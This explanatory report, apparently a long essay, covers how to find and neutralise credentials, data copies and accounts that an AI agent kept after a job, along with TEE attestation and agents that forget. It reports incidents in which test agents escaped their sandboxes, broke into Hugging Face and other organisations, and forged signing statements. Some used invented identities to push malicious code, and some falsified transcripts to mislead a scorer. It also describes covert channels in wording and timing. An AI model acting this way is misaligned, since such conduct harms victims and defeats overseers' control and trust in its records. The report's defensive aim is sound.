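| Password or access token | Replace it and revoke the old one | Nothing, once every system refuses it |
| Encryption key | Encrypt with a new key from now on | Opening old encrypted files that the agent also copied |
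| Signing key | Replace it and tell others to reject the old one | Forging backdated documents for people who don't check |
| Knowledge of a security flaw | Patch the flaw | Attacking other systems that still have it |
| Customer records or source code | Nothing that makes the copy useless | Whatever it was good for before |

The retailer may need to change a password on more systems than it expects, because people reuse passwords. If an employee also used the administrator password on an unrelated supplier's website, the agent can still log in there.

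An encryption key, unlike a password, can still be used after its owner replaces it. Suppose the agent copied the retailer's encrypted backup on Monday and learned its key on Thursday. On Friday the retailer encrypts the backup again with a new key and destroys the old one. The agent can't read the new version, but it can still open Monday's copy with the old key because decryption doesn't go through a server. Barker and Barker note that a leaked key exposes past as well as future data encrypted with it. They recommend limiting the damage in advance by using each key for only one person's data or a small group's. If the retailer had used a separate key for every 100 customers, one leaked key would open 100 records instead of 10,000.

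A leaked signing key also casts doubt on older signatures, because the agent could sign an order today and date it last month, before the retailer revoked the key. Barker and Barker suggest trusted timestamps, which can show that a genuine document existed before the leak.

The retailer can treat a security flaw somewhat like a password. Once it has patched the flaw, it can repeat the attack to check that it no longer works. But the agent's knowledge of the flaw remains useful against anyone else who runs the same software without the patch.

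Customer records and source code can't be replaced to make a kept copy useless. The retailer can rotate any passwords it finds in its code, but it can't make the code secret again. The CISA leak included a detailed map of the agency's internal systems, which doesn't expire, according to the account of that leak. An organisation could make such a map out of date by rebuilding its systems, but this would take far longer than changing a password. The retailer can only warn the customers whose records were copied and watch for misuse.

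### Decoy credentials and marked copies

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, looks like a real password but gives access to nothing. The retailer puts it in a file the agent can read but has no reason to use, and sets the server to raise an alarm if anyone tries it. daily.dev's *What the Mythos-ready briefing says about credentials* reports that a briefing signed by more than 60 security leaders names decoys and rotation as critical controls.

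Nobody could guess a decoy that is a long random string, so if someone tries it a month after the job, somebody kept it. The alarm doesn't show who it was. It might have been the agent, an employee of the operator or a thief who broke into the operator's logs. It could even have been a researcher, because people who search the web for leaked keys, as Demir and colleagues did, test them by trying to log in. The retailer can narrow this down by giving each agent a different decoy and keeping no other copy where people or programs might find it.

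After rotation, the old password can also serve as a decoy. If the server can recognise it when refusing it, each attempt to use it is a sign that a copy survives somewhere. The most common source will probably be one of the retailer's own scripts that nobody updated, so this works better if the agent had a password that nothing else used.

The equivalent for data is a marked copy. The retailer adds invented customers to the records it gives the agent, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. If an advertisement arrives at one of those addresses, someone has used that copy of the records. The retailer must keep the invented customers out of its real orders and accounts. An agent that compares two differently marked copies could find the invented customers and remove them.

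The number of marks matters too. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 records are invented and someone emails 100 customers chosen at random. The chance that they miss every invented customer is about 90%. With 100 invented customers it is about 36%.

Silence from a decoy says even less if the agent rarely uses what it holds. Suppose the retailer puts the chance that the agent kept its credentials at 10%. If it did, it has a 10% chance of trying one in any month, and one in ten of its credentials is a decoy. The chance of an alarm in a given month is then only 1%. If q is the retailer's initial estimate and p is the monthly chance of an alarm from an agent that kept the credentials, then after n quiet months

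Pr[kept | quiet] = q(1 − p)^n / (q(1 − p)^n + 1 − q)

With q = 10% and p = 1%, one quiet month lowers the estimate from 10% to 9.9%, and a quiet year lowers it to 9.0%. Halving it would take more than six quiet years. If the agent had a 90% chance of trying the decoy in the first month, one quiet month would lower the estimate to about 1%. If the agent suspects that some of its credentials are decoys and tries none of them, p is zero and the estimate stays at 10% however long the retailer waits.

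## Finding the copies and accounts an agent left elsewhere

The retailer can rotate the administrator password because it knows the password exists. It doesn't know about the hosting account the agent opened to rehearse the migration, or the copy of the backup stored there. Once someone points out the account, closing it might take an afternoon, but the retailer still couldn't tell whether its list of secrets, copies and accounts was complete.

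The retailer can ask the hosting company whether an account on the list is closed, but to check that the list is complete, it would have to search every service the agent could have reached during the week. An account is at least easier to find than a hidden file, because its provider needs a record of it for the login to work. The retailer could find all the agent's accounts if every provider searched its customer database and answered honestly, but in practice it has to guess which providers to ask.

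### Where an unknown account leaves traces

The operator's network records are a good place to start because they show which outside addresses the agent's machine contacted. A connection to a hosting company unrelated to the job would stand out. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the records usually identify the company but not the account. If the agent worked through an intermediary, only the intermediary's address appears. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 relayed traffic through someone else's account on an outside service.

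Most services send an email to confirm a new account, so the retailer and the operator can search their mailboxes for these messages. They will miss any account that the agent opened with a throwaway address, and any that it took over from someone else, because that confirmation went to the original user.

Payments can also point to accounts the agent opened, though not to free trials. If the agent spent $430 of its $500 but the invoices add up to $418, the other $12 may have gone to a host that nobody mentioned.

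The hosting company has the best evidence, including when and from where the agent signed up, how it paid and what it stored. It can also look for other accounts opened from the same machine. But it will probably refuse to discuss the account with anyone but the customer, who, as far as it can tell, is the agent or the operator.

The retailer can't close the account either, because only the hosting company or someone with the login can do that. If the agent signed up in the operator's name, the operator can ask the company for control of the account. If the agent took over an existing account, the rightful user can change the password. Whoever closes the account should first save a record of what it contained and who downloaded it, since closing it may destroy the only evidence of further copies.

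After the account is closed, people who downloaded the files still have them, and copies may remain in the hosting company's backups for a while. Any password stored in the account keeps working until its owner changes it.

An agent can leave access behind without hiding anything. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how agents that companies no longer use keep their credentials and access to company systems.

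### What OpenAI's agents took and made

The retailer would at least know what it had lent the agent, whereas Hugging Face had lent nothing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August makes it possible to draw up much of the inventory:

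| What the agents took or made | Where it went | Can a clean-up make it useless? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's production credentials | The agents' message board, public datasets and an outside account | Yes, by rotating them |
| Four private code repositories | The agents downloaded them | No |
| A 16 MB private archive | A public Hugging Face dataset, encrypted and in five parts | Not for anyone who has copied the parts and has the key |
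| A 731 MB private file | A machine rented from the cloud company Modal, then OpenAI's research systems | No |
| Control of an outside user's account | The agents used it for storage from 9 to 13 July | Yes, but the files need separate removal |
| 22 administrator accounts | Inside OpenAI's systems | Yes, by deleting them |

The credentials gave access to Hugging Face's databases, cloud services, code and internal messaging, and dozens of them were keys to other companies' services. Each of those companies is another place to look for accounts and copies.

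A search for the 16 MB archive by name or fingerprint could easily have missed it, because it was in five encrypted parts, none of which looked like the original. Within hours, the agents had downloaded the 731 MB file first to the Modal machine, which belonged to an unrelated customer, and then to OpenAI's own systems, so an investigator who stopped after finding the first copy would have missed the second.

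The agents mostly took over outside accounts instead of opening new ones. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Agents also tried to open accounts, but OpenAI has not seen any attempt succeed, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. By 28 July, OpenAI had counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents used during the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI had also found a few more accounts that agents had entered during other tests.

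When an agent takes over an account, its rightful user may notice something odd. Takeovers were probably hardest to notice in the two accounts that the agents only read from, since nothing in them had changed.

Hugging Face also needed time to establish what the agents had accessed. On 16 July, it reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. By the time it published a detailed timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it had established that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary, warns that such findings are limited by the evidence. Even if the reviewed logs show no bulk copying, data may have left by a route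 those logs don't cover.

HiddenLayer, an outside security company, came across some of the files the agents had left elsewhere. The agents had stored their tools and stolen material in public Hugging Face repositories, two of which anyone could read. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports that the company's software catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510 without logging in. Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, as a routine safety check, and VirusTotal's subscribers can still get them. Deleting the two repositories would leave copies with at least HiddenLayer and VirusTotal.

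One of the credentials in those files was for a database and had no expiry date. HiddenLayer reported it to the affected party, which could rotate the credential and make every copy useless. The collection also included a file describing the layout of Hugging Face's internal systems, and nobody could make copies of that file useless in the same way.

### The clean-up, by date

OpenAI had already done one cleanup before the intrusion. On 26 June, agents created two administrator accounts on an internal server that supplies software packages, where they had also been leaving messages for one another. The server stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 6 July.

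Rebuilding a system removes even the accounts and files that nobody has listed, so it avoids the inventory problem within that system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of the response did not know the message board existed, but the rebuild wiped it anyway. The rebuild removed the agents' notes but did not change what their model had learned, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board on the rebuilt server. OpenAI had trained the model while the old board was in use, and it thinks that training probably made the idea of such a board more obvious to the agents.

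The clean-up after the intrusion took about two weeks:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face rotated the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines |
| 20 July | OpenAI removed the 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. It had also begun preserving and removing public files from the outside storage account |
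| By 23 July | OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model's family, and it locked down the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shut down another saved version from the same family, which it had missed |

OpenAI moved the saved versions of the model into restricted storage, removed the copies it found in their original locations and began encrypting the weights with new keys. Ordinary runs don't change a model's weights, so these steps are not evidence that the weights contained stolen secrets. The steps did prevent people from using the model, which had done most of the damage, so METR's investigators could not question it.

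The last entry in the table shows the risk of relying on an operator's inventory. OpenAI was looking for copies of its own model on its own computers, with the whole company working on the response, and it still overlooked one for six days. A stolen password is probably harder to find than a large model, because it takes up only a few bytes and needs no hardware until somebody uses it, while the model's weights take up a great deal of space and need expensive hardware to run.

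### How a different model used a stolen key

On 13 July, agents copied the package server's signing key. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, when the server was still accepting administrator statements signed with that key.

On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents built on a different internal model found the key in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in. The earlier agents had encrypted the key but left behind what was needed to decrypt it, along with code for forging the signed statements. The new agents used these to make themselves administrators. On the same day, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys for its research systems.

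Even if OpenAI had erased the earlier agents on 14 July, along with their context, stored memory and model weights, the new agents would still have got in. The new agents had not stolen the key themselves, but they could read what the earlier agents had left. Erasing an agent does not erase the copies it left elsewhere, and anyone who finds those copies can use them.

An operator should keep the inventory open after shutting down the agent. Each copy needs its own entry and someone responsible for it until the copy is gone or useless. Looking for an intruder's programs isn't enough. OpenAI points out that the agents could create new administrator credentials at any time, so they didn't need to keep a program running on the server.

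Accounts can also outlast agents. At 16:48 on 19 July, an agent created another administrator account. OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37 but did not delete the account until 00:55, more than seven hours later. Anyone with its password could presumably have used it in the meantime.

### Accounts under false names

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an agent leaving accounts for others on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

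In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. An agent also left public instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and followed them.

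A false identity has no rightful user who might notice something wrong. The maintainer could see the names but could not directly tell that one agent was behind them, while AISI had the agent's transcripts but no control over the website. Drawing up the inventory required several kinds of records. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff first noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped all the runs within an hour, then went through the transcripts to find what the agents had done. GitHub helped remove what was left on its site.

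Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes on the same day that AISI released its findings.

### Action logs as evidence

An operator's logs can reveal intrusions that the victims have missed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these intrusions by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The earliest dated from April, and two of the organisations had not noticed anything, as State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports.

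Victims can use an agent's logs too, if they can get them. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved logs that the agents had left on the outside machine they worked from. It combined these with its own records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. It needed AI to analyse so many actions, but commercial models refused to process the attack data, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers. Hugging Face noted that this also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. An investigator who sends such logs to an outside service makes new copies of the secrets they are trying to track down.

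Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the most detailed test of OpenAI's logs during six days at the company. METR published their findings. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, including about 6,000 files that the investigators could identify. Any of those files might have contained a copy of something stolen. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning.

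Roughly 7% of those transcripts were false in places. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while another ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. Every case it found was a small and obvious test, such as a command that should have printed one word but appeared to print another. But METR's automated search missed some known cases, and the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

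OpenAI agrees that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. It also found little evidence that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile if they refer to the same logs. OpenAI may mean that the agents never altered its records after they were written, and METR didn't find a successful case of that either. But a record can also be false from the start, if an agent tampers with the result of a command before the system stores it. This is just as bad for an inventory, because a transcript might show the agent listing the files in a folder when it was really sending one of them somewhere.

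The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about their plans to deceive the scorer, and METR found no sign that they were interested in falsifying that reasoning. They also had to set up the false commands through actions that the transcript did record. An auditor can therefore search for an agent's stated intention to copy something as well as for the command that copied it. This is only a partial check, and it might not work on an agent that expected an auditor to read its reasoning.

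Records are safer where the agent can't reach them. Some agents found logs on their own machines and realised they could edit them, but concluded that the real record was elsewhere. The copy of the message board that METR studied was less secure, because OpenAI collected it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything important, but could not rule it out.

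METR did not audit what the agents had kept. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so METR did not examine the reuse of the signing key on 19 July. METR also agreed not to assess how far the intruders had got, or whether OpenAI's investigation and clean-up were adequate. It relied on data from OpenAI, although it could ask for more and received it several times. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

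The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR caught its AI analysts making several errors, including overlooking a large amount of data. It didn't see any of them lie, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. An auditor could reduce this risk by having an unrelated model repeat the search.

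### Estimating how much is missing

No search can show that an inventory is complete, but comparing two searches can give an idea of how much they have missed. Suppose the retailer finds 12 outside accounts in the agent's transcripts and 10 in the network records, with 8 appearing in both. The network search found 8 of the 12 accounts in the transcripts, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the accounts, there must be about 15:

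estimated total ≈ (accounts in first search × accounts in second search) / accounts in both = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

The two searches together found 14 different accounts, so they probably missed about one. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a later catch.

The calculation assumes that an account missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. A careful agent would break that assumption. If it reached some accounts through an intermediary and falsified the transcript whenever it used them, both searches would miss those accounts, and the estimate would still be 15 however many there were.

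METR similarly compared the message board with the transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that created each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' machines reset.

That coverage is good for working out how the agents behaved, which was METR's purpose, but poor for an inventory of copies and accounts. If the transcripts lack even 5% of the activity behind 70,000 messages, they lack the actions behind 3,500 of them, and any one of those actions could have copied a password. The sample also came only from the main message board, so it could not have revealed an account that no agent mentioned there. METR knew that agents had shared some files through outside services.

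The retailer can narrow the search considerably by limiting, before the job starts, which services the agent may contact. If the network allows connections to only five companies, the retailer has to ask only those five to check their customer databases. OpenAI is now limiting its research systems to a short list of approved destinations. But it had also restricted the agents' network access before July, and they got past the restrictions. The list of permitted services is therefore a complete list of places to search only if the agent could not do the same.

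## Hardware attestation and agents built to forget

An inventor trying to sell an idea has much the same problem as the retailer. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) calls this a fundamental paradox because a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing.

Arrow suggested that buyers might fall back on what similar information had been worth in the past. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, explain that this could leave only worthless information for sale, because buyers offer an average price, sellers with better ideas refuse it, and the average keeps falling. Patents and confidentiality agreements help, but the owner of the information must detect and prove misuse.

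The paradox would disappear if a buyer could inspect an idea and then forget it unless he paid. People can't forget on demand, but it may be possible to build an AI agent that can. The retailer could also use such an agent to check its records during the week and forget them on Friday. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives a medical example in which potential blood donors hesitate to reveal their HIV status to an AI system that screens them. An AI that forgets their answers is one possible remedy.

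The argument that deletion can't be proved depends on the holder being able to keep a copy where the verifier can't look. Hardware can prevent this by fixing which program will receive the secret, and what may leave the machine, before the secret arrives.

### How a machine shows which program it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer, enforced by the processor, that other programs on the machine can't read or alter. It should keep out even the operating system and the company that runs the machine. Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check which program is inside. If the operator ran the migration agent this way, the job would go as follows:

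1. The operator gives the retailer the agent's program. The retailer, or an auditor it trusts, reads the program and computes its hash.
2. The operator starts the program in the TEE, and the processor computes the hash of what it has loaded. This hash is the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker has certified. The signed statement includes a fresh random number from the retailer, so that the operator can't reuse an old statement, and a public key that the program has just generated.
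4. The retailer checks the signature and compares the measurement with its own hash.
5. If they match, the retailer encrypts the database password with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program in the TEE can decrypt it.
6. The agent does the job. The program releases only what its rules permit, such as records addressed to the new server and a message that the migration has finished.
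7. The program ends. The processor had encrypted the program's memory with a key that never left the chip, and it now discards that key, so nobody can read what remains.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the same sequence for confidential data in general. The owner releases a file, or the key to it, only after the machine requesting it has passed attestation. The paper distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the machine, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation gives the retailer evidence for that choice.

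The measurement has to cover both the agent's program and the software that starts it, because that software could interfere with the program. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, then hands control to that program, which measures the operating system before handing control to it.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that the isolation must cover the language model, the agent's state, its tools and its messages to other agents. Many agents send their context to a model on another company's servers. If the migration agent did so, the password would leave the TEE in the first request that contained it, so the model has to run under the same protection. This looks practical, since Schlegel and Sun cite a test in which protection on Nvidia's AI chips changed performance by less than 7%.

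### What the measurement doesn't prove

After these steps, the retailer knows that a particular program ran on the protected hardware and received the password, but not whether other copies of the password exist. For example, the attestation would not reveal that one of the retailer's employees had emailed the password to the operator.

The measurement also doesn't show that the program is free of flaws. A TEE running mem0, which kept the text of deleted memories, would have produced a valid attestation. The program must not save anything for later runs, even encrypted, because a later run might be able to decrypt it.

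A language model makes the inspection harder because nobody can predict everything it will do by reading its weights. The measurement can confirm that the weights are the approved ones, but the rules about what may leave the TEE therefore belong in a conventional program around the model, one small enough for an auditor to read in full. Even then, a permitted output could contain a hidden message.

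### Selling an idea through two agents

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, calculated how such hardware could change Arrow's problem. (The title is a play on NDA, a non-disclosure agreement.) In their model, an inventor has an idea worth ω if a buyer invests in it. Without a buyer the inventor can make only α₀ω from it, where α₀ is above 0 and at most 1. Only the inventor knows ω, and the buyer won't invest without seeing the idea. If the inventor discloses all of it, the possible payoffs are:

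| | Inventor receives | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | α₀ω | 0 |
| Disclosure, and the buyer pays a price P | P | ω − P |
| Disclosure, and the buyer takes the idea without paying | 0 | ω |

A buyer who has seen the idea saves P by not paying. The inventor anticipates this and discloses nothing, so the inventor gets α₀ω and the buyer gets nothing.

With the hardware, the inventor and the buyer each send an agent into a TEE. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, which has a budget to spend, and they bargain. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor together. If either declines, it deletes the session. The buyer can no longer take the idea without paying, so disclosure is safe. The agents divide equally whatever the idea earns beyond what the inventor could have made alone, which gives a price of

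P = α₀ω + ½(ω − α₀ω) = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2

If an idea is worth $800,000 with investment and α₀ is 0.2, the inventor would make $160,000 alone. A deal adds $640,000, which the two sides split equally, so the buyer pays the inventor $480,000 and keeps $320,000. Without the hardware, the inventor would have $160,000 and the buyer nothing.

Stephenson and colleagues then let the buyer's agent make random errors. If it offers $450,000 instead of $480,000, the inventor's agent refuses and both sides lose the deal. If it offers $780,000 for the idea, which is worth $800,000 to the buyer, the buyer keeps only $20,000. A budget limits this loss. If no idea in this market is worth more than $1 million, the correct price is never above $600,000, so the buyer gives its agent that much and keeps at least $200,000. Averaged over ideas of every value up to $1 million, the buyer breaks even with errors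 of up to $400,000 in either direction without a budget, and up to $600,000 with one.

The buyer could tell its agent to bid slightly high so that fewer deals fail. Stephenson and colleagues find that, for very large errors, this benefits the buyer only if θ is below one-half. The formula for θ always gives a value above one-half, so bidding high does not help when errors are that large.

In the model, the inventor's agent can err only by revealing too little of the idea, which makes the deal smaller. The model leaves out the error that matters most to the retailer, which is an agent revealing something it should have kept secret.

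### Why an operator might want its agent to forget

Schlegel and Sun show that the ability to forget is useful in many dealings besides the sale of ideas. They imagine a pill that permanently erases chosen memories. People who take it remember doing so, and everyone else can see that they took it. For an AI agent, a TEE could do the erasing, and attestation would let others see that it had happened.

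In one example, which they credit to Wei Dai, a shop deals with the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days, and the shop knows only that it lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the customer buys on the first day, a shop with a memory will raise its price on the second. The customer expects this and is reluctant to buy. In equilibrium the shop charges 0.3 on the first day, and only customers willing to pay at least 0.6 buy. It charges them 0.6 on the second day and everyone else 0.3 again. Its average revenue is

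0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

A shop that visibly forgets its customers charges 0.5 each day. Half of them buy on both days, so it earns 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The shop earns more by forgetting, but only if its customers can tell it has forgotten, because otherwise they would still hold back from buying.

An operator could have a similar commercial reason to run its agents in a TEE, since clients might let an agent see more if they could check that it would forget. Schlegel and Sun also consider information that someone may use only once. Two hostile countries could let each other's generals inspect their weapons and then negotiate, without either general using what he saw to plan an attack.

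### Do language models speak more freely when protected?

These benefits depend on the agent disclosing more inside a TEE than elsewhere. In an early trial with the board game Diplomacy, however, language models formed fewer and weaker alliances when their negotiations had this kind of protection. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, suspected that the models couldn't tell whether they were protected, and designed an experiment to find out what evidence models respond to.

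They gave ten models the role of an inventor's agent. A buyer's agent asked each one for the full technical details of an invention, and another model scored the reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed). There were ten inventions and four descriptions of the agent's surroundings, with five runs of each combination, or 2,000 runs in total. The average scores for all ten models, and for three of them separately, were:

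| What the model learned about its surroundings | All ten | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt said there was no TEE | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.587 | 0.629 |
| The prompt said there was a TEE | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.894 | 0.750 |
| The prompt said so and an attestation check passed | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.926 | 0.219 |
| The prompt said so and an attestation check failed | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.437 | 0.009 |

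An unsupported claim in the prompt raised average disclosure by almost half. A failed check reduced disclosure in every model. After a passed check, seven models disclosed more than they had with the claim alone, and three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 71%. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models respond reliably to signs of danger but can't reliably verify that they are safe.

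No agent in the experiment ran in a TEE, and the check results were invented. A failed check contradicted the prompt, so the models may have reacted to an apparent attempt to deceive them. That would explain why they disclosed less than when they were told there was no protection. It is also debatable how much a passed check should reassure a model, because the model sees only text that somebody else could have written. The retailer can avoid relying on the model's judgment by having its own software check the attestation before sending the password.

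### Who made the chip and who has the machine

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the chip maker, because the signature is credible only with the chip maker's certificate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for their processors. A government might be able to defeat the protection by forcing a chip maker to hand over keys and a cloud company to intercept data. The post acknowledges that the part about the chip makers is speculative.

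One reply is to split the secret among several TEE providers. Stephenson and colleagues consider five providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret by colluding. They assume that the chance of detecting three colluders is 4.4%, and that each would then lose its whole TEE business, worth about $7.5 billion. Stealing a secret worth ω doesn't pay as long as each colluder's expected gain is no greater than its expected loss:

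(1 − 0.044) × ω/3 ≤ 0.044 × $7.5 billion

This holds for secrets worth up to about $1 billion. Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc. The penalty would also mean little to a small operator that owns its own servers and has no such business to lose.

In 2025, several research groups showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection cheaply. KU Leuven announced that its researchers, working with the University of Birmingham, had extracted sensitive data from protected servers with a device costing less than 50 euros. Two related attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, extracted the keys that sign attestations. According to the forum post, each needed at most about $1,000 of equipment, and the researchers used the keys to forge attestations that passed the standard checks. SC Media reports that the keys obtained in TEE.fail could also undermine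 the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

An operator with such a key could run the cheating agent from the deletion argument on an ordinary computer and send the retailer a signed statement that the approved program was running in a TEE. The retailer would then send its password to that agent.

Intel can often repair flaws in software by issuing updated components, and attestation lets outsiders check whether a machine has them, as Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains. But in its announcement on *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its protection is not meant to cover physical attacks of this kind, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations.

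Outsiders would find it difficult to get at a machine in a large cloud company's guarded data centre, but the retailer's doubts are about the operator. If the operator owns the server, it can open the case whenever it likes. The retailer should therefore insist on a machine that the operator rents from somebody else, and it needs a way to check that the program is running there.

A standard attestation doesn't show who has the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from Intel, proposes adding a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The retailer could then reject any machine that didn't belong to a cloud company it trusted. It would still have to trust that company's staff not to tamper with the machine.

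### How yes-or-no answers add up

Suppose that the hardware works perfectly and the approved program may tell the operator only "yes" or "no". The operator wants the five-digit console code, 61947, and asks whether it is above a certain number:

| Question | Answer | Codes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Is it 50,000 or higher? | Yes | 50,000 |
| Is it 75,000 or higher? | No | 25,000 |
| Is it 62,500 or higher? | No | 12,500 |
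| Is it 56,250 or higher? | Yes | 6,250 |

Each answer reveals one bit, meaning it halves the possibilities. Seventeen answers are enough to find the code, because there are 100,000 codes and 2^17 is 131,072.

A well-designed program would refuse such questions, but they can be less obvious. In the market for ideas, a buyer could privately instruct its agent to decline any battery design that doesn't use lithium. If the agents fail to agree, the buyer has a clue about the design even though the TEE has deleted the session. The buyer would learn something else from another meeting with different instructions. An inventor can limit this by refusing repeated meetings or by approving the other agent's instructions as well as its program.

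Even a single bit of information can be valuable. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Rival programmes would have benefited just from learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had succeeded, because they could have stopped pursuing other approaches.

If a program releases at most b bits in total, an observer's chance of guessing the secret can grow by a factor of at most 2^b:

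Pr[correct guess afterwards] ≤ 2^b × Pr[correct guess beforehand]

Ten yes-or-no answers could raise the chance of guessing the console code from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 98. The chance of guessing a random 128-bit key would still be no more than about 3 in 10^36. Limiting the output therefore protects long random secrets very well but does little to protect a fact with few possible values.

The limit has to count everything an observer can see. If a final report has 128 places where either of two words would fit, such as "finished" and "completed", a dishonest program could encode a 128-bit key in its choices. A price of up to $600,000, stated to the cent, has about 60 million possible values and can carry almost 26 bits. A program that can choose which second of an hour to reply in can send nearly 12 bits through timing alone.

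The retailer can reduce these leaks by requiring fixed wording, rounded amounts and replies at set times. It must also stop the operator from restarting the program to get a fresh allowance of answers. Cryptographers have studied one-time programs, which can run only once, and Schlegel and Sun note that practical versions need TEEs. The retailer can get much of the same effect by sending the password to only one run, because a restarted program would generate a new public key and have to request the password again.

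The migration is easier to protect than a negotiation because most of its output goes to the retailer. If the program encrypts everything it sends so that only the retailer's servers can read it, a message hidden in the wording doesn't reach the operator. The operator can still see the amount and timing of the traffic, so these need limits too.

### A service that uses the password for the agent

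Never giving the agent the password is simpler for the retailer than using an agent that forgets it. The retailer runs a small service that stores the password, and the agent sends it requests such as "copy the customer table to the new server". The service checks each request against the rules for the job, logs in, carries out the command and sends back the result without the password. On Friday the retailer sets the service to refuse the agent's requests, so it doesn't have to replace the password or rely on short-lived credentials expiring.

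Schlegel and Sun describe a similar arrangement for a person on holiday who wants a friend to watch for urgent messages without reading the rest. A language model in a TEE could use the email account, pass on news from the family and keep everything else private. They report that this kind of delegation is already possible.

The retailer should write the rules carefully, because the service will carry out any request they allow, even a harmful one. If the agent can request any command, it can create a second administrator account or display a settings file that contains the password. The retailer should allow a short list of commands and refuse the rest. The retailer should also run the service itself, because if the operator runs it, the operator has the password. If the retailer can't do that, the service could run in an attested TEE.

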